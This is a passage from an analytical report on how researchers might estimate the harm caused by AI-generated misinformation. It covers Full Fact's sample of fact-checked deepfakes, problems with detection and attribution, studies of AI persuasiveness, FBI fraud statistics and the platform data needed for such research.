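Popular items were not necessarily risky. Twenty-two of the 112 items had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. By contrast, a fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

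The researchers say a claim *causes* a harm if it creates a false understanding that was an essential factor in the outcome, though not necessarily the only one. A claim *contributes* if it substantially reinforces a false understanding that eventually becomes essential to what someone does. The first definition is close to the counterfactual used for attributable deaths, since the harm would not have occurred without an essential factor. The second is looser, because if someone sees 50 posts making the same false claim before acting on it, each may have contributed even though removing any one of them might have changed nothing.

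Neither definition accounts for substitution, the possibility that human-made content would have led to the same harm. If an AI-generated video persuades someone to take a dangerous remedy, the false belief is essential to the harm, even if a human-made video would have produced the same belief a day later. The 46 items are therefore cases of potential harm from false claims that AI may have helped to present, a larger category than potential harm caused by AI.

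### The health cases

Ten of the 112 items concerned health or medicine. The main example of a direct risk to health is a deepfake (a video that uses AI to copy a real person's appearance or voice) of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. According to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025), someone altered footage of a conference talk so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommend a plant-based probiotic. The video had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account.

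Some viewers clearly believed the video, including one who commented that the products sounded worth trying but were expensive. But it had 459 comments, about one for every 800 views, and commenters may be more or less credulous than other viewers. The same problem affects the cruise ship video, because the researchers relied on sceptical comments to conclude that too few people had believed it.

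Nobody has documented an illness caused by the supplement video. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe the products as ineffective and potentially harmful, but Full Fact did not check the health claims in its investigation. The researchers cite a precedent from Tanzania, where HIV patients took their drugs less reliably after seeking a cure from a healer. This case shows how a false remedy can kill by displacing an effective one. But a woman with hot flushes may have no treatment to abandon, or may take the supplement alongside her existing treatment.

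Another item was an AI-generated image that appeared after the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025. It showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who had been injured in the shooting, smiling as someone applied fake blood to his face. The image drew antisemitic abuse and threats against Ostrovsky. The researchers judged that sustained abuse of this kind could damage his physical or mental health, but found no evidence that it had.

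Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues discuss a series of fake political announcements, including one, supposedly from the government, claiming that the National Health Service would charge people over 60. The false claim could lead older patients to put off seeing a doctor. To find out whether it affected health, researchers would have to check whether appointments fell among people over 60 but not among those just under 60.

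The harm from a false claim also depends on whether people can act on it. In 2026, many people in Hong Kong believed false claims about the benefits of unpasteurised milk. This milk can be dangerous, but the researchers saw little potential for harm because nobody could buy it there.

### Potential for harm is not a measured effect

The 46 items are 41% of the sample, but the potentially harmful share of all false AI content could be much lower. Full Fact chooses claims partly because they might affect people's lives or have spread widely, and it checks some that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. Suppose 10,000 false AI posts are circulating and 100 of them could cause harm. If fact-checkers choose 46 of those 100 and 66 of the other 9,900, then 41% of their sample is potentially harmful, compared with 1% of all the posts.

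Judging that a post could cause harm also does not establish how likely that harm is. A post with a one in ten chance of starting a riot and a post with a one in a million chance could both meet the criteria, so the count of 46 items is not an estimate of actual or expected victims. The researchers state that the conditions for harm were present and that proving actual harm would take further research.

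The method for judging a claim's potential for harm comes from a study of 250 false claims that circulated in Africa. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a 2024 trial of the method on 100 claims. After the trial, outside researchers warned that different people would find it hard to apply the method consistently. They also recommended keeping records of claims judged harmless, so that the ratings could be tested. If harm followed those claims as often as it followed claims judged dangerous, the ratings would be useless as predictions. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, lists an independent comparison of the predictions with real outcomes as a goal for the year.

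### How investigators establish provenance

Full Fact's most common evidence of AI, found in 68 of the 112 items, was a visible or audible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands or a newsreader who paused in odd places. In 63 items, something conflicted with verified facts, and in 60 there was no sign of the reports that a real event would have produced. These last two kinds of evidence show that an item is false but give little indication of how it was made, because they would also be present if someone had used ordinary editing software.

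Watermarks were the strongest evidence, and 36 items had either a watermark or a written disclaimer. Of these, 18 came from Google's Gemini, and in 13 of those, investigators could detect the mark only with SynthID, a Google system that embeds an invisible signal in an image or video. OpenAI and Nvidia began adopting SynthID in 2026. Content credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA, are secure records that a camera or editing program attaches to a file to show who made it and how they changed it. A screenshot of the image does not include that record.

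Finding a watermark is much more informative than not finding one. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes a video that had no detectable SynthID watermark but showed a sign behind the doctor reading "Mayo Cliniric Medical". The maker had probably used a tool without SynthID. Even when found, a watermark cannot show whether AI created the whole scene or changed a detail in a real one. Audio is harder still, because experts often cannot distinguish a cloned voice from a good impersonator.

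A survey that asked people how much AI-generated content they had seen would mostly measure how much they had recognized as AI-generated. In a YouGov poll reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), only 3% of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated.

### How missed detection biases an estimate

If investigators detect 400 of 1,000 false AI posts, their count is too low by a factor of 2.5. The error in total views may be larger, because the most convincing fakes are the hardest to detect and the most likely to spread. If the 400 detected posts average 5,000 views each and the 600 missed posts average 10,000, investigators count 2 million of the 8 million views. Multiplying by 2.5 to correct for the missed posts would give 5 million.

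Failing to detect AI posts also distorts comparisons between AI and human-made content. For example, 100 AI posts might each lower vaccination intentions by 2 percentage points, and 100 human-made posts might each lower them by 1 point. If investigators mistake half of the AI posts for human-made ones, the group labelled human-made contains 150 posts with an average effect of 1.33 points. AI posts then appear to lower intentions by 0.67 points more than human-made posts, instead of 1 point more. Wrongly labelling human-made posts as AI would also shrink the measured difference.

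Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts on X, some AI-generated and some not. They drew the posts from Community Notes, which lets users add corrections. Their sample is far larger than Full Fact's, but it would miss any convincing fake that no user recognised as misleading.

Trends in AI misinformation are especially hard to interpret. As AI tools improve, they produce fewer glitches, so investigators detect a smaller share of AI content, but the spread of watermarks helps them detect more. The reported amount could therefore rise or fall even if the true amount stayed the same.

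### AI and human persuasion compared

The formula for harm due to AI also requires the effects of AI and human-made versions of the same claim. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans on average. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

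Even with that narrow interval, the meta-analysis cannot rule out a difference that would matter here, because the effects of misinformation are also small. In the 2020 vaccine experiment described earlier, one false post lowered intentions by roughly 0.04 standard deviations, judging by how widely answers varied in a later experiment. An AI advantage of 0.09 would more than triple that effect.

Four of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis concerned health. Two used stories written by GPT-4, and two used pro-vaccination messages written by the older GPT-3. The vaccination trials also measured how effective people thought the messages were, and people may rate a message highly without changing their minds. These four comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how well current AI systems promote false cures.

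Newer AI systems can be more persuasive than people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss UK policy with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary persuaders shifted people's attitudes by 4.7 percentage points and elite debaters by 8.3. AI shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

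Much of this advantage came from writing more and faster. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone scrolling past a post sees only a short text or clip, so speed and volume give AI little advantage there.

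Despite this result, AI posts may still be more persuasive than the posts they replace. The coached debaters shifted attitudes by 9.7 points, about twice as much as ordinary people had in the first experiment. A professional propagandist's post may therefore be as persuasive as the AI post that replaces it, while an ordinary user's post might have half the effect. With *s* at 90%, AI would account for 10 of the 100 illnesses in the first case and 55 in the second.

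These experiments used text, so they cannot show how much more persuasive a deepfake is because it uses a real doctor's face. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to watch the deepfake, a video of an unknown person promoting the same product, or an unrelated video. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) has this basic structure for political text, with 7,996 people who each read human-written, AI-written and off-topic paragraphs. In a health trial, researchers would also need to correct the false claim afterwards and measure something closer to behaviour than an opinion, such as whether people click a link to buy the product.

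### Cheap production and limited attention

AI makes false videos much cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to watch them. If the number of false videos grows tenfold, most of the new ones may go unseen. The earlier research on concentrated exposure also suggests that the people most interested in false health claims already had plenty to watch.

How far an item spreads often depends more on who shares it than on how it was made. An AI-generated image of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital had more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it. An AI-altered image of a shooting in Minneapolis had more than 9 million after a retired US general posted it. In *When Power Meets the Wellness Algorithm*, Kent similarly attributes the reach of health misinformation in general to powerful people, trusted influencers and algorithms that reward engagement.

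The opposing argument is that production used to be a serious constraint. Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to help scammers and spreaders of disinformation overcome a shortage of human workers. Full Fact's sample contains many near-identical videos in which a cloned voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announces a fine or a new restriction. The charity also found a blog on how to earn money from deepfake supplement videos, with advice on choosing whom to impersonate and writing scripts in several languages.

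Researchers' methods can also miss mass-produced content. Ten thousand videos with 500 views each total 5 million views, but fact-checkers would probably ignore every one of them. A sample of fact checks mainly contains items that attracted attention, so it is poor evidence on whether many small items add up to a large effect.

Personalisation could make each view more likely to influence the viewer. A video aimed at people with a particular cancer might reach them when they are choosing a treatment and are willing to spend time watching. But only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues tested personalised messages, and it concerned politics. Personalised health misinformation is a plausible danger, but this evidence cannot be used to estimate how much harm it causes.

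Much of the disagreement depends on what AI content displaces. Even when attention is limited, harm may grow if a false AI video replaces accurate advice from a doctor, though people spend no more time watching videos. The harm changes little if the video replaces a false human-made one.

### Money, violence and illness

Fraud is the easiest of these harms to trace, because victims usually know how much they paid, when, and what contact came before the payment. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints overall, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI-related cases were about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

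The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related cases, compared with $20,699 overall. The difference could come partly from the types of scam involved, so it does not show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 71% of the total. Investment scams tend to cost victims more than other frauds, and they made up only about 41% of all losses.

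Even these figures do not measure losses due to AI. The FBI warns that they may be too low, and many victims may never learn that a voice or photograph was fake. But some victims would have been deceived by a human caller too. If scammers would have obtained 90% of the $893 million without AI, then AI caused $89 million of the reported losses.

Violence is harder to attribute because a crowd can have many reasons to be angry, even though police know when and where an attack happened. In August 2025, a video that spread in Indonesia appeared to show the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. About two weeks later, protests peaked and a crowd looted her home.

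It is not clear whether AI produced the video. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) quotes her calling it a deepfake, but also reports her saying that someone had spliced together clips from a real speech. According to the news agency ANTARA, the finance ministry also called it both a deepfake and an edited excerpt. The OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025) records it as AI-generated. If someone only cut and rearranged real footage, the looting does not belong in a count of harm from AI.

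The video was also only one of several possible causes. APSN (2025), a website that republishes Indonesian news, reports that the minister had angered people with real remarks about teachers' pay and by comparing taxes to alms. *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how the death of a motorcycle taxi driver under a police vehicle turned online anger into street protests. It also mentions an old clip of a legislator dancing, which someone had reposted with a misleading caption. The clip shows how easily human-made content can serve the same purpose as an AI-generated video.

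Crowds also attacked the homes of several members of parliament, according to Tempo's *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025). This suggests that the minister might have been targeted even without the video, though the video may have made that more likely. Investigators could ask people arrested for the looting what they had seen and check their phones, but someone who joined a crowd may not know why it first went there.

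Illness is usually the hardest harm to trace. It may begin months after someone sees a video, it often has other causes, and doctors have little reason to ask about TikTok. Some of the 365,000 viewers of the supplement video would also have fallen ill in the following year anyway. Some of the accounts promoting the supplements used links that appeared to contain referral codes, which could connect a video to purchases. But a purchase record doesn't show whether the buyer took the product or what effect it had. An immediate poisoning is easier to trace, as the datura cases in India show.

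### Which methods carry over

Most of the earlier methods can measure the effect of a false claim whether or not it appears in AI-generated content. To isolate the effect of AI, each needs additional data, much of which only platforms hold.

| Method | Use for AI-generated content | Platform data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting deaths from a harmful choice | Sets a rough ceiling on deaths from false claims about that choice | None for the ceiling |
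| Surveys of false belief | Measure how many people believe a claim | Viewing histories, to show where they met it |
| Multiplying reach by persuasive effect | Compares AI and human-made versions in trials, then applies the difference to real audiences | Views of each item, repeat views and provenance |
| Natural experiments | Compare people whom an accident exposed to more or less AI content | Views by place and day, and dates of changes to the feed |
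| Epidemic models | Convert missed vaccinations into infections and deaths | Exposure by place, separately for AI and human-made content |
| Investigating single cases | Works backwards from an injury or attack | The person's viewing history and the original file |

If a video generator became available in one country before another, researchers might treat the gap as a natural experiment and compare false beliefs in the two countries. Videos made in one country for viewers in another would weaken that comparison. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a BBC investigation that traced anti-immigration AI videos aimed at Britain to makers overseas. Moderation errors are a better basis for natural experiments. TikTok left the supplement video up because of such an error, and if these errors are unrelated to a video's content, researchers could compare similar videos that the platform removed early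 and late.

A platform could measure substitution directly by hiding detected AI health misinformation from a random half of its users. If those users see 100 fewer false AI videos per 1,000 people but 80 more human-made videos with the same claims, *s* is about 80% for that kind of content. Researchers could also compare how many people in each half clicked on links to buy the products. The experiment would not require showing anyone additional misinformation, but undetected AI videos would remain in both halves and reduce the measured difference.

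To study illness rather than clicks, researchers would have to link viewing histories to health records, as they would for private chatbot conversations. They would also have to enrol very large numbers of people, because each person would probably see only a few relevant videos.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues had to rely on incomplete view counts because the major platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data, and encrypted services provide even less. They recommend that the government create a secure system to give independent researchers access. To be useful for estimating harm, that system would need to include posts that platforms have deleted, along with their view counts and any provenance data. Otherwise, researchers would mainly be studying fakes that moderators missed or decided to leave up.
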